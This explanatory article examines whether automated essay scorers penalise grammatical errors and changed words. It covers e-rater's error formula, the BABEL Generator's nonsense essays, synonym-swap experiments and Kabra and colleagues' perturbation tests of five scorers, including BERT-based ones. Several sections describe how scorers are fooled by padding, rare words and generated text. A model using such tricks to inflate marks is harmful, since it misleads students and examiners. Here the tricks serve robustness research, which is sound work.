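# Do automated essay scorers penalise grammatical errors and changed words, and do different models agree on the penalty?

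## How essay scorers work and how a penalty is measured

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to mark essays. In an influential 1966 demonstration, Ellis Page's system took 32 measurements of each of 276 essays by high school students, and its marks correlated at 0.65 with the average human mark. According to Beigman Klebanov and Madnani's *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (2020), such programs now mark the Pearson Test of English on their own and work alongside human markers on the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, and the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools.

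Researchers usually test how an automated essay scorer ("scorer" for short) treats a good essay with grammatical mistakes or slightly wrong words by damaging an essay's grammar or replacing some of its words, then comparing the new mark with the original. The penalty is the original essay's mark minus the damaged essay's mark, so a positive number is a loss. Sometimes the damaged essay gets the higher mark, which is called a reversal.

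### Four kinds of scorer

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) sorts scorers into four kinds by how they get from a text to a mark.

A feature-based scorer calculates a weighted sum of measures that people have chosen, such as the rate of grammatical errors or the average word length. One example is E-rater, the engine of the American testing organisation ETS. According to ETS, E-rater's features include the proportion of grammar, usage and mechanics errors, and the weights come from comparing the features with human marks on a set of training essays. If an edit adds an error that the program detects, and errors carry a negative weight, the mark goes down unless the same edit raises it by more through another feature.

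A neural scorer is a network that uses no such list. It turns the words into numbers and adjusts its internal weights until its output comes close to the human marks on the training essays. Some networks detect patterns among neighbouring words, and others carry information along from the start of the essay to the end. The network has no built-in rule about grammar, so an error lowers the score only if errors and low marks went together in the training essays and the network learned the connection.

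A fine-tuned transformer scorer starts from a language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on a smaller set of marked essays. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, built a scorer on BERT with a simple design: BERT converts the essay into lists of numbers, the program pools these into one list, and a final layer reduces that list to a single mark. Training shrinks the squared gap between this mark and the human one. (Adjusting BERT itself, as well as the final layer, made no significant difference to their results.)

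A prompted LLM scorer is a general large language model that receives an essay and a rubric (the written criteria for each mark) and returns a mark. It needs no training on marked essays, though the prompt may contain a few. Yang and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4o to act as an educator and work step by step, and gave it the rubric and three sample essays with marks of 6, 3 and 1. *Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation* (2025) reviews research in which prompted scorers often do reasonably well but tend to be less accurate than fine-tuned transformers. Prompted scorers have no fitted weight for grammar, so the size of any penalty depends on how the model applies the rubric's wording.

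### When errors should cost marks

Whether a good scorer should take marks off for bad grammar depends on the rubric. On the GRE's Issue essay, a top mark calls for "superior facility with the conventions of standard written English", though the essay may contain minor errors. Under that rubric, a scorer might properly ignore a single slip in a long essay but ought to lower the mark if every sentence contains a mistake. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani note that in content scoring, which aims to find out what students know about a subject such as biology, some spelling and grammar errors are acceptable as long as the required information is there.

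A mark has construct validity if it measures the skill that the test's designers meant to measure. A scorer that ignores twenty grammatical errors fails this standard in a language test but meets it in a biology test.

Human judgement can't settle the matter without a rubric either. In a 1961 study that Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe, Diederich and colleagues asked 53 readers from various professions to sort students' essays in order of merit, deliberately without defining merit. Their analysis of 300 essays found five schools of thought among the readers, and findings like this led to the development of rubrics. One school gave priority to mechanics, including grammar and punctuation, and another to wording. The rest cared most about ideas, form or "flavor".

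Overstability is a scorer's failure to change its mark when an essay has changed in a way that should matter. Oversensitivity is a large change in the mark after a change that should matter little. Identifying either fault also depends on the rubric, because only the rubric determines which changes to an essay should matter. The contrast goes back to *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Jia and Liang (2017) observed that image classifiers can change their answer when a few pixels change but the picture looks the same, while programs that answer questions about a passage can treat two sentences as equivalent when a changed word has altered the meaning. Singla and colleagues later applied both terms to essays.

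### Agreement with human marks

Researchers mostly judge scorers by their agreement with human markers, and the standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). *DSBench* (2024), which includes an essay-scoring competition among its tasks, sets out the calculation. Let O be a table in which the entry O_ij counts the essays that got mark i from the human and mark j from the scorer. Let E be the table that would result if the two sets of marks were unrelated, while each marker still gave out every mark as often as before. With N possible marks, each disagreement gets a weight:

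w_ij = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

QWK is then one minus the ratio of the weighted disagreement that occurred to the weighted disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij)

On a scale from 1 to 6, a disagreement of one mark has a weight of 0.04, two marks 0.16, and five marks 1. Identical marks give a QWK of 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adopts the convention that 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" agreement and 0.8 or above is "almost perfect". A scorer usually can't reach 1 because human marks contain errors. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives the highest agreement that even an ideal scorer could reach given those errors.

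A high QWK does not show what a scorer responds to. Students who argue well also tend to write more, spell better and use a wider vocabulary, so a scorer can match human marks by tracking any of these. Page openly measured correlates of quality, which he called "proxes", instead of quality itself. Singla and colleagues worked out how much each word contributed to the mark from their BERT scorer, then deleted words, starting with those that contributed least. QWK was still at least 95% of its original value after they had deleted one word in four, even though the deletions left the text ungrammatical.

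QWK also does not measure severity separately. Severity is how low a scorer marks overall, regardless of how it ranks the essays. A plain correlation cannot detect it. QWK falls when one marker is much harsher than the other, but *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) points out that the QWK value does not show whether the scorer marks higher or lower than humans, or by how much.

### The perturbation test

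To learn what a scorer responds to, one has to change the essay. A perturbation is a controlled change, such as putting a verb in the wrong form in every sentence. The tester scores the original, makes that one change, scores the essay again and records the difference, then does the same for many essays. Here are five invented essays on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Essay | Original mark | Mark after damage | Change |
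|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The mean change is −0.2, so the mean penalty is 0.2 marks. To compare this with the penalty on a test marked out of 60, we divide it by the highest possible mark minus the lowest, here 6 − 1 = 5. The result, 4%, is the penalty as a share of the scale. The share of essays marked lower is 40%, and the share marked higher is 20%.

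One essay in five gained a mark after the errors were added, but a reader who saw only the mean would conclude that the scorer takes a little off for bad grammar. A different scorer that left four of the essays unchanged and took one mark off the fifth would have the same mean change of −0.2, or 4% of the scale, without raising any marks. When Singla and colleagues shuffled the order of sentences in essays given to real scorers, almost half of the marks that changed went up and the rest went down, so the rises and falls would largely cancel in an average.

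For this reason, *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020), which tested five scorers and introduced several of these measures, reports the shares of essays marked higher and lower, along with the average size of the rises and of the falls. The averages are ambiguous because the paper describes a mean over only the essays that rose (or fell), but its formula divides by all the essays tested. In the example above, the average rise is a full mark by the description and 0.2 by the formula. The shares depend on the scorer's scale. A rise of 0.01 counts as "marked higher" if the scorer gives decimals, but would be lost in rounding if it gives whole marks.

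Some studies report Cohen's d, which is the mean difference divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the marks spread. It shows how large the penalty is relative to the ordinary differences between essays. Values of d from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same kind of standard deviation. For the marks in the table, d is about 0.13 with the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of marks, and about 0.24 with the standard deviation of the changes. Rises and falls also cancel out in d, as they do in the mean.

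A scorer's overall severity has little effect on the measured penalty. If a scorer marks every essay one point low, it does so both before and after the damage, and the subtraction removes the offset. The exception is at the bottom of the scale, where an essay that already has a 1 cannot lose anything, so a very severe scorer can appear to penalise errors only lightly.

Scorers that give several marks, say for grammar, organisation and ideas, can have a separate problem called halo, where one overall impression of the essay affects the marks on each criterion. With strong halo, adding only grammatical errors could also lower the mark for ideas. Sunkavalli found that asking an LLM for each mark in a separate request roughly halved the halo.

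### Meaning, length and repeated runs

A perturbation rarely changes only one thing. Jia and Liang note that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which is a particular problem with synonyms. Singla and colleagues give the example of replacing "agility" with "cleverness" in a sentence about what an exercise requires, which leaves the sentence grammatical but loses its original meaning. Two expert raters who compared essays before and after such replacements recommended a lower mark in 78% of cases. A penalty for changed words may therefore be a penalty for a different or false statement, and bad grammar can obscure meaning too.

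Edits can also change an essay's length, which is easier to overlook. Dropping every "the" shortens the essay, and replacing short words with phrases lengthens it. Kabra and colleagues measured the effect of length by inserting text into essays, either holding the total length constant or letting the essay grow. When they inserted the text at the start, letting the essay grow increased the share of essays marked higher by 12% on average. A scorer's preference for length could therefore hide a real penalty for errors, or produce a reversal unrelated to grammar.

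Prompted LLM scorers can also give the same essay a different mark each time, whereas a trained network or a weighted sum of features normally returns the same mark for the same text. A language model picks its words partly at random, to a degree set by its "temperature", and even a temperature of zero does not always remove the variation. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 60 scripts of physics essays six times at temperature zero. No script got the same total on all six runs, and some varied by as much as 15 marks out of 100. Only about 10% of the marks for individual essays were identical across all six runs, compared with about 90% of the marks for short structured questions over five runs.

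Models differ a good deal in how much their scores vary when they mark the same essay repeatedly. On Thai bar-exam essays at temperature zero, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports almost no variation over three runs for Claude 4.6 Opus, some for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more for GPT-5.4 Pro. A high reliability coefficient doesn't guarantee identical scores either. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), the coefficient for a single run of a GPT model was 0.935, yet exact agreement between its runs averaged 36%.

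A reversal from a prompted LLM scorer therefore means little without a baseline. Suppose a model marks 100 undamaged essays twice, and 18 score higher the second time. If 20 out of 100 then score higher after their grammar is damaged, the damage may explain none of the gains. Scoring the originals repeatedly shows how often marks rise when the text has not changed, and only an excess over that rate counts as evidence of reversals. Averaging several runs of each version also makes the estimate of the penalty less variable. It does not make the marks more accurate, since Sunkavalli found that repetition does not change a scorer's severity.

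## Exam engines that count errors: e-rater and the systems used in schools

ETS has used e-rater since 1999 and has published the list of features it uses to score essays. Competing engines of the early 2000s used dozens or even hundreds of measures that their makers mostly kept secret. With e-rater's published list, one can predict roughly how grammatical errors should affect an essay's score before running any test.

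### From errors to a mark

*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version of e-rater with ten features. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two measure organisation and development, and two measure how common and how long the essay's words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same question at each mark.

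The engine finds grammatical errors by counting how often each pair of neighbouring words or parts of speech occurs in a large body of edited text. It then searches the student's essay for pairs that occur much less often than expected, such as "he have". The main types of error it reports are faulty agreement, badly formed verbs, wrong words, missing punctuation and typing mistakes.

The engine then adds one to the number of errors in each category, divides by the number of words in the essay and takes the logarithm. For an essay of n words with e detected errors, the value is:

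x = log((e + 1) / n)

The formula adds one because an essay may have no errors, and zero has no logarithm. The engine standardises all ten features by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then takes a weighted average of the results and rescales it so that the marks have the same mean and spread as a human marker's. The weights can come from a statistical fit to human marks or from expert judgement.

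Attali and Burstein do not derive a penalty from this, but it follows from their description. Suppose a tester adds k errors that the engine detects, all in one category, and changes nothing else. The length of the essay cancels out, and the loss is:

penalty = c × log((e + k + 1) / (e + 1))

Here c is a constant that depends on the category's weight and the scale. The first detected error in a clean essay lowers the score about seven times as much as the tenth. Adding five errors to a clean essay lowers its score nearly five times as much as adding five to an essay that already has ten. A test that adds errors to good essays would therefore show a larger penalty than one that adds the same errors to weak essays, even with the same engine.

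Length can also offset errors. A 400-word essay with one detected error gets the same error-rate value as a flawless 200-word essay, because (1 + 1)/400 equals (0 + 1)/200. Error rates are only part of the calculation, and in the models Attali and Burstein fitted, organisation and development generally had the largest weights.

Attali and Burstein warn that when an engine fits weights to many overlapping features, the same feature can raise marks on one essay question and lower them on another. E-rater V.2 has fewer features, and its designers can limit the weights to prevent this. An engine without such limits could, in principle, give credit for errors on some questions.

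### Errors that the engine misses

The k in the formula is the number of errors the engine detects, which may be far fewer than the essay contains. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) collects the detection rates for Criterion, the classroom version of E-rater. Criterion found only about 25% of preposition errors and 40% of article errors. About 20% of the preposition errors it reported were false alarms, as were 10% of the article errors. Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT and a critic of automated scoring, took these figures from studies published between 2006 and 2014, so the present engine may do better.

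At those rates, if a tester put one wrong preposition into each of 100 essays, the error count would stay the same in about 75 of them. The engine would seem to penalise bad prepositions lightly because it had missed most of them. Programs detect badly formed verbs much more reliably, so the same number of verb errors would probably lower scores more, regardless of how the rubric weighted the two.

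Perelman suspects that this unevenness affects real candidates. On the GRE's Issue essay, E-rater marked candidates from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human markers did, and it marked African American candidates lower than human markers did. Perelman suggests that missed article errors contribute to the first gap, and that the second arises because E-rater is good at finding non-standard verb forms. ETS researchers had offered another explanation for the first gap. Coaching schools teach candidates to memorise long passages, which are grammatical but somewhat off topic, and human markers who recognise them give low marks. Both explanations fit the higher marks for Chinese candidates. Adding article errors to some essays and correcting them in others would show how much of that gap the missed errors could explain.

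Later versions of e-rater do more than count separate errors. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list the features of the 2016 version, which include one for prepositions and collocations (words that usually go together) and an overall measure of grammaticality. This measure uses a language model and counts of short word sequences, so an odd sequence may lower the mark slightly even if the engine does not identify a particular error. In the 2006 version, an undetected error adds nothing to the error rates.

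### Longer and rarer words

E-rater V.2 measures vocabulary with an index of how frequently each word occurs in English, and word length as the average number of letters per word. Rarer and longer words raise the score, but neither feature measures whether a word suits the sentence. Replacing 20 words in a 400-word essay with synonyms that are each four letters longer would raise an average word length of 4.5 letters to 4.7. If the student had overused the replaced words, the essay's style score might also rise, because the style feature counts excessive repetition as a fault.

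The same replacements can lose marks on other features. "Powerful tea" contains a longer word than "strong tea", but it is an unusual pair, so the engine may count it as an error. The replacements may also make the essay's vocabulary less like that of the best essays on the question. So the list of features alone doesn't show whether a swap will raise or lower the mark.

In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) used GRE essays to test whether candidates could gain marks by memorising impressive synonyms to use in the exam. According to Cahill and colleagues' summary, a program replaced up to 5% of the words in each essay, picked at random, with longer and rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same mark, and only a fraction of the marks went up.

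In this perturbation test, at least four essays in five received no penalty because their marks did not change, so no more than one in five could have gained.

Perelman objects that too few words were changed, since 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words and a well-coached student might replace many more. The objection is fair, and the result is best read as a finding about light substitution. It gives little reason to think that memorising a short list of synonyms would help most candidates, but it doesn't show how E-rater would score an essay in which every fifth word had changed.

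Other engines might respond differently to the same swaps. An ETS patent by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, describes a general method for comparing them. It measures "score lift", which is the mean penalty with its sign reversed. When replacing words with synonyms, the patent suggests choosing either the longest or the least common alternative.

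The patent also reports how three engines scored the same answers after other changes. Repeating an answer two extra times raised one engine's marks by 0.18 points on average and had less effect on the other two. On four of the ten questions, some combination of repetition, words copied from the question and added academic words raised the same engine's average mark by more than a point. Cahill and colleagues describe a similar study by Higgins and Heilman, who tested three open-source scorers of short answers and found that susceptibility varied greatly. Higgins and Heilman also warned that an engine's susceptibility cannot be judged from its design alone, so calculations like the ones above cannot replace testing.

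### Essays written to fool E-rater

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) ran a less controlled test before the synonym experiment. In *Stumping E-Rater*, they invited experts in writing, language technology and related fields to write essays that E-rater would mark higher or lower than they deserved. Human experts also marked the essays, and the researchers compared the two sets of marks.

The writers found it easier to get marks that were too high than too low. Repeating the same paragraphs worked at the time, as did varied sentence structure, phrases that signalled the steps of an argument, and sophisticated vocabulary. The study measured the gap between E-rater's mark and a human's. It could not measure a penalty for any one of these features because there was no original version of each essay to compare with. E-rater V.2 later included checks that flagged anomalous or bad-faith essays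 and withheld a mark.

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL Generator, the best-known attempt to fool E-rater. It takes one to three keywords and produces a meaningless essay of well-formed sentences and rare words. They based the design largely on Attali and Burstein's description of E-rater. E-rater gave 6, the highest mark, to an essay containing the clause "the domain that solicits thermostats of educatee can be more considerately countenanced".

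Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to an ETS website that offered GRE practice. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Length probably helped, since 14 of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman had made longer essays by mixing paragraphs from two shorter ones.

The essays also contained grammatical errors. One that scored 6 included "a affirmation" and the non-word "enlightenmented", so a few errors do not rule out a top mark from e-rater. But Perelman did not submit a corrected version of the same essay, so the penalty for these errors is unknown. E-rater may have deducted nothing, or it may have deducted marks that the essay's length and vocabulary more than made up for.

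Cahill and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, generating 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of E-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5. The 2016 version, with new measures of grammaticality and coherence, marked many of them somewhat lower, but marks did not change on one task, which asks candidates to summarise and compare two sources. The researchers agreed that the marks were still much higher than the essays deserved.

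Their explanation is that the engine scores an essay by a weighted sum of its features. BABEL essays use such rare words that their vocabulary values do not overlap with those of ordinary essays. A person might take such an extreme value as a sign that something is wrong, but in a weighted sum a higher value just raises the score.

Cahill and colleagues left the sum unchanged and trained a second program to recognise BABEL essays from the same features. It correctly sorted all 41,260 essays in a test set that mixed BABEL essays with real ones that had similar marks. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams. The counts for the separate tasks add up to 90 flagged essays, although the abstract gives 76, the count for one task alone. Human markers had given all but one of the flagged essays a 1 or judged them unscorable. In an important exam, a flag would send the essay to another human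 marker.

Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem nobody had, because no candidate can run the BABEL Generator in an exam room. Candidates can still pad their essays and memorise rare words, and Perelman doubts that the detector would catch this. Cahill and colleagues partly agree. They call BABEL an extreme case and say that an essay with only some nonsense might be harder to identify but also less likely to fool the engine. The synonym experiment supports the second point, at least for small amounts of substitution.

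According to the ETS rules that Perelman quotes, the final GRE essay mark was the average of a human mark and E-rater's if the two closely agreed. If they did not, a second human marked the essay and ETS dropped E-rater's mark. So a full-point penalty from E-rater would take at most half a point off the final mark, provided the human mark stayed the same.

None of these E-rater studies adds grammatical errors to otherwise unchanged essays. The synonym experiment changed words, Powers and colleagues used essays written for their study, and the BABEL studies used generated essays. Their evidence on grammar is limited to the engine's formula and its detection rates.

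### Texas and Estonia

In December 2023, Texas introduced an automated engine to mark written answers on STAAR, its state school tests. Humans review a quarter of the scores. State officials say that the engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT, because it does not learn from one answer to the next. That rules out one way marks might drift, but we cannot tell from it how much a grammatical error lowers a score.

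Texas schools' requests to rescore written answers on the STAAR reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Menchaca (2026), *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. Humans did all the rescoring. In 2026 they raised more than 13,300 reading scores, about one for every five requests.

Humans had given the original mark in 42% of the corrected cases, so the corrections don't by themselves show that the engine is too harsh. Since the engine does most of the initial marking, human marks seem, if anything, overrepresented among the corrections. But we can't compare the two error rates without knowing how many of the requests concerned each kind of mark. Schools also choose which answers to send, and have good reason to pick those that look undermarked.

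In the rescoring, a second marker reads the same answer, so this is not a perturbation test either. The mark may rise because the first marker punished spelling too heavily, missed a good point or misjudged a borderline case.

Estonia is considering automated help with marking its national school-leaving essays. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used 781 year 9 essays and 764 year 12 essays from a 2024 trial exam. Two people had marked each essay. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models scored the essays using the official rubric, and the researchers also assessed them with statistical measures of language. The study found that automated scoring could match the performance of human markers and that its marks tended to fall within the human range.

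A mark raised on appeal is weak evidence against computer marking, because appeals also raise marks given by people. In Estonia, where people mark the existing year 12 exam, 60% of the 96 appeals in 2024 led to a higher score.

The Estonian rubric affects how an engine should count errors. It awards 0 to 3 points on each of nine criteria, for a maximum of 27 before the exam board applies its weights. One criterion covers spelling and word forms, and another covers punctuation. Markers judge spelling by the number of errors, but they must separate accidental typing slips from real mistakes in word forms and count each type of mistake only once. A student who makes one type of mistake ten times should therefore lose no more points than a student who makes it once. Under e-rater's 2006 formula, the penalty for ten detected errors in an otherwise clean essay would be about three and a half times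 the penalty for one.

Markers using a rubric like this count errors themselves, so the number of corrections an essay needs should predict its human mark. But this correlation would not prove that a scorer penalises errors, because it compares different students. Good spellers also tend to argue well, so the correlation would remain even if a scorer ignored spelling and marked only the arguments.

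One could test a scorer directly on the Estonian essays by putting ten mistakes of the same type into one copy of an essay and ten of different types into another. Under the rubric, the second copy should lose more marks. A scorer that deducted the same amount from both would be penalising errors, but not in the way the exam requires.

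## Five scorers tested on damaged school essays

The direct way to find out how much scorers penalise bad grammar is to damage the grammar of real essays and score them again. Anubha Kabra, Mehar Bhatia, Yaman Singla, Junyi Jessy Li and Rajiv Ratn Shah did this with five scorers in the study that introduced the shares and averages described earlier. They posted it in 2020 and formally published it in 2022. They wanted tests that anyone could run on any scorer, whatever its design. Some tests add song lyrics or false statements, some delete sentences, and one replaces the whole essay with BABEL text. Two deal with grammar and wording.

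### The essays and the scorers

The essays come from ASAP, a public collection that the Hewlett Foundation released for a scoring competition in 2012. American school students wrote them in answer to eight questions. Question 1 asks for a letter to a newspaper about computers, marked from 2 to 12, and question 2 for an argument about censorship in libraries, marked from 1 to 6. Questions 3 to 6 ask for short answers about a text, for example on the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building. These answers average about 150 words and are marked from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. Question 7 asks for a story about patience, marked out of 30, and question 8 for one about laughter, marked out of 60. One mark is a third of the scale on question 3 but less than 2% on question 8.

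Kabra and colleagues damaged 2,600 of these answers and gave them to five scorers:

- EASE is an open-source, feature-based scorer. Its 14 features measure length, parts of speech, the use of words that separate good essays from weak ones, and overlap with the question.
- LSTM-MoT is a neural scorer that reads the words in order and keeps a running summary. It averages the summaries from every point in the essay and turns the average into a mark. "MoT" stands for "mean over time".
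- SkipFlow also reads in order, but it compares its summaries at points some distance apart to estimate how well the essay hangs together.
- Memory-Nets compares an essay with stored essays whose marks it already has, and predicts a mark from the ones it most resembles.
- The BERT-based scorer uses BERT to turn sentences into numbers, then combines the output of several networks with measures that people chose. It is a hybrid and not a plain fine-tuned transformer.

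### Broken grammar and swapped words

The grammar test changes word order, inserts wrong articles, breaks subject-verb agreement, and replaces ordinary words with text-message spellings. In an invented example, "The girl walks to a shop" becomes "Walks the girl to a shop" when the word order changes, then "Walks an girl to a shop" with a wrong article, and finally "Walk an girl 2 a shop" with broken agreement and a text-message spelling.

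Only some of the errors in this test are strictly grammatical. A neural scorer can use only the words it can represent as numbers, and these may not include a spelling like "gr8". Part of any penalty may therefore be for unfamiliar spellings.

The word test replaces one randomly chosen content word in each sentence with a synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It doesn't check whether the synonym fits the sense of the sentence. In one of the paper's examples, "happy man" becomes "grinning man", which is grammatical but means something different.

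In another example, an essay's mark rose from 9 to 10 after the swaps. Only three of the eight scales go that high, so the extra mark was worth 10% of the scale if the essay answered question 1, about 3% if it answered question 7, or under 2% if it answered question 8. Kabra and colleagues chose this example for display, so it doesn't show how often such rises happen.

The grammar test is much stronger than the word test because it can damage every sentence. A typical answer to questions 3 to 6 has about six sentences and 150 words, and the word test changes about six of those words, or 4%. The substitution in the E-rater experiment by Bejar and colleagues was equally light.

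How far the marks should fall depends on the rubric. In an early version of the paper, the researchers wrote that the questions' rubrics did not value grammar, so small changes in the marks were largely consistent with them. That claim can't be right for all eight questions, because the rubrics for questions 7 and 8 have a separate criterion for conventions, which covers grammar and spelling. It is more plausible for the short answers about a text, where a scorer that ignored broken grammar might be following the rubric.

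### What each scorer did

Across the five scorers, 36% of the ungrammatical essays got a higher mark than the originals. EASE gave higher marks to about 83% of the ungrammatical essays, which accounts for nearly half of the increases. If the overall figure gives each scorer equal weight, the other four gave higher marks to about 24% on average.

LSTM-MoT was at the other extreme. Kabra and colleagues reported that it gave lower marks to 89% of the altered essays in the grammar, word and sentence-shuffling tests combined. They calculated this figure as 100% minus the 11% of essays whose marks rose, so it also includes any whose marks stayed the same.

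Memory-Nets and SkipFlow each raised the scores of more than half of the altered essays in the same three tests combined. They can't both have done so for more than half of the ungrammatical essays, because the shares of those essays whose scores were raised by the four scorers other than EASE add up to only about 97%. So at least one of the two raised scores more often after word swaps or shuffling than after grammatical errors were added. Kabra and colleagues do not include the BERT-based scorer among those that raised more than half.

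The size of the changes also varied. The paper lists average rises and falls by scorer for the tests that delete sentences, which give an idea of how far each scorer's marks tend to move:

| Scorer | Altered essays marked higher (grammar, words and shuffling) | Average rise after deletions | Average fall after deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-MoT | 11% | 5.9% | 26.4% |
| BERT-based | half or fewer, by implication | 14.4% | 23.8% |
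| SkipFlow | more than half | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| Memory-Nets | more than half | 30% | 21% |
| EASE | more than half | 9.8% | 5.9% |

Memory-Nets changed its marks by large amounts in both directions. After deletions, it raised the marks of 54% of the essays and lowered the rest. Kabra and colleagues concluded that it responded to the damage, but not in a consistent direction. SkipFlow's marks changed much less. Singla and colleagues later examined both kinds of network to look for an explanation.

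The researchers calculated the average fall from only the essays whose marks fell, as in their written description. Their formula divides by all the essays, which doesn't fit the published figures. When they added song lyrics to answers to question 5, EASE raised 100% of the marks, to the nearest percent, yet the average fall was 6%. That would be impossible if the average included every essay.

If the percentages are shares of the scale, we can estimate each scorer's mean penalty. The drops in LSTM-MoT's marks averaged 23% and the rises about 6%, which gives a mean penalty of about 20% of the scale over all the altered essays. Over the same three tests, the drops in EASE's marks averaged about 20% and the rises about 10%. On the grammar test, 83% of EASE's marks rose and 17% didn't. If the three-test averages also hold for the grammar test alone, EASE's mean penalty there is about −5%, meaning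 that the errors raised its marks on average.

Most scorers penalised grammatical damage more than word swaps. Fewer essays rose in score, except with EASE, and the average fall was about 4 percentage points larger. This is only weak evidence that scorers weight grammar more heavily than wording, because the grammar test damages much more of the essay. A fairer comparison would break the grammar around one word per sentence in one copy of an essay and swap one word per sentence in another.

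Marks changed less on the four argumentative and narrative questions than on the short answers about a text. Kabra and colleagues suggest that the short answers are more vulnerable because they contain few sentences and take much of their vocabulary from the question. The same scorer could therefore seem to penalise grammatical errors heavily or lightly depending on which essays the tester chose.

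### Why EASE's marks could rise so often

A scorer can raise the scores of most essays but only slightly. After Kabra and colleagues added song lyrics to answers to question 3, EASE raised the scores of 82% of them, by an average of 9%. One mark on the 0 to 3 scale is 33%, so most of these rises must have been smaller than one mark, and EASE evidently gave fractions of a mark in these tests.

On the four argumentative and narrative questions, EASE's score rises averaged less than 4% over the three tests, which is less than 0.4 of a mark for question 1. If an exam rounded to whole marks, a rise of 0.4 would change the final mark in about two cases out of five. Students would often see no difference between the two essays' marks, but the rise would still count as a reversal in the study.

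Kabra and colleagues do not identify what raised the marks. The possible causes below are inferred from EASE's features and are not results from the study.

Length has the most influence. In one set of fits, removing the length features from EASE lowered its QWK from 0.626 to 0.601, a larger drop than from removing any other group. These features count things like characters, words and commas. Reordering the words changes none of these counts, so most of the basis for a high mark remains. Less influential features can then decide whether the mark rises or falls slightly.

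One of these features could raise an essay's score for bad grammar. EASE looks for sequences of parts of speech that do not occur in a sample of correct text, and it uses both the number of these sequences per word and the total number. Long essays usually contain more of them and usually get higher marks. When EASE fits its weights to human marks, it might therefore give the total a small positive weight, and an essay with newly broken grammar would gain from that feature. Attali and Burstein warned of this kind of problem. Anyone with a trained copy of EASE could check the sign of the weight.

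Word swaps may lower EASE's scores only slightly because EASE uses WordNet to count synonyms of words in the question, and the word test takes its replacements from the same database. If a student writes "computer" and the test replaces it with a listed synonym, EASE can still count the new word as relevant. A longer synonym also raises the average word length.

The other tests fit an explanation based on length. Averaged over the eight questions, EASE raised the scores of about 80% of essays with added song lyrics and 67% of those with added false statements, but only 47% of those with a quarter of the text deleted. The 83% for broken grammar is close to the figure for song lyrics, so EASE probably doesn't reward bad grammar in particular. It tends to raise scores after many kinds of edit, as long as the essay doesn't get shorter.

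### Different edits, nearly identical changes

The same results contain a more serious problem, which Kabra and colleagues do not discuss. For each scorer and question, the average rises and falls hardly depend on what the researchers did to the essay. These are the figures for question 6, the one about airships, with the average rise before the average fall:

| Scorer | False statements added | A quarter of the text deleted | Song lyrics added |
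|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-MoT | 8% / 52% | 6% / 53% | 9% / 51% |
| EASE | 21% / 7% | 19% / 4% | 22% / 7% |
| SkipFlow | 7% / 5% | 6% / 5% | 8% / 5% |
| Memory-Nets | 38% / 16% | 38% / 17% | 38% / 16% |
| BERT-based | 14% / 28% | 14% / 29% | 14% / 28% |

(The code that Kumar, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Calling Out Bluff*, released with the study's first version numbers the last two scorers the other way round. The averages for deletions, which the later version lists by name, match the order used here.)

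A scorer that responded to these edits would probably not change its marks by the same amount when an answer lost a quarter of its text as when it gained some song lyrics. The other seven questions show much the same pattern, so most of the measured change seems to come from something other than the edit.

The "original" marks may not have come from the same scorer under the same conditions. If the researchers compared each scorer's marks for damaged essays with human marks for the originals, for instance, the averages would mostly reflect how harshly the scorer marks in general and its ordinary mistakes. LSTM-MoT would then appear to penalise every kind of damage heavily simply because it gave low marks. But the paper's examples list different original marks for different scorers, which suggests that the scorers did produce them. Differences in rounding, or between two trained copies of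 the same scorer, could also shift the marks. The published figures do not show which explanation, if any, is right.

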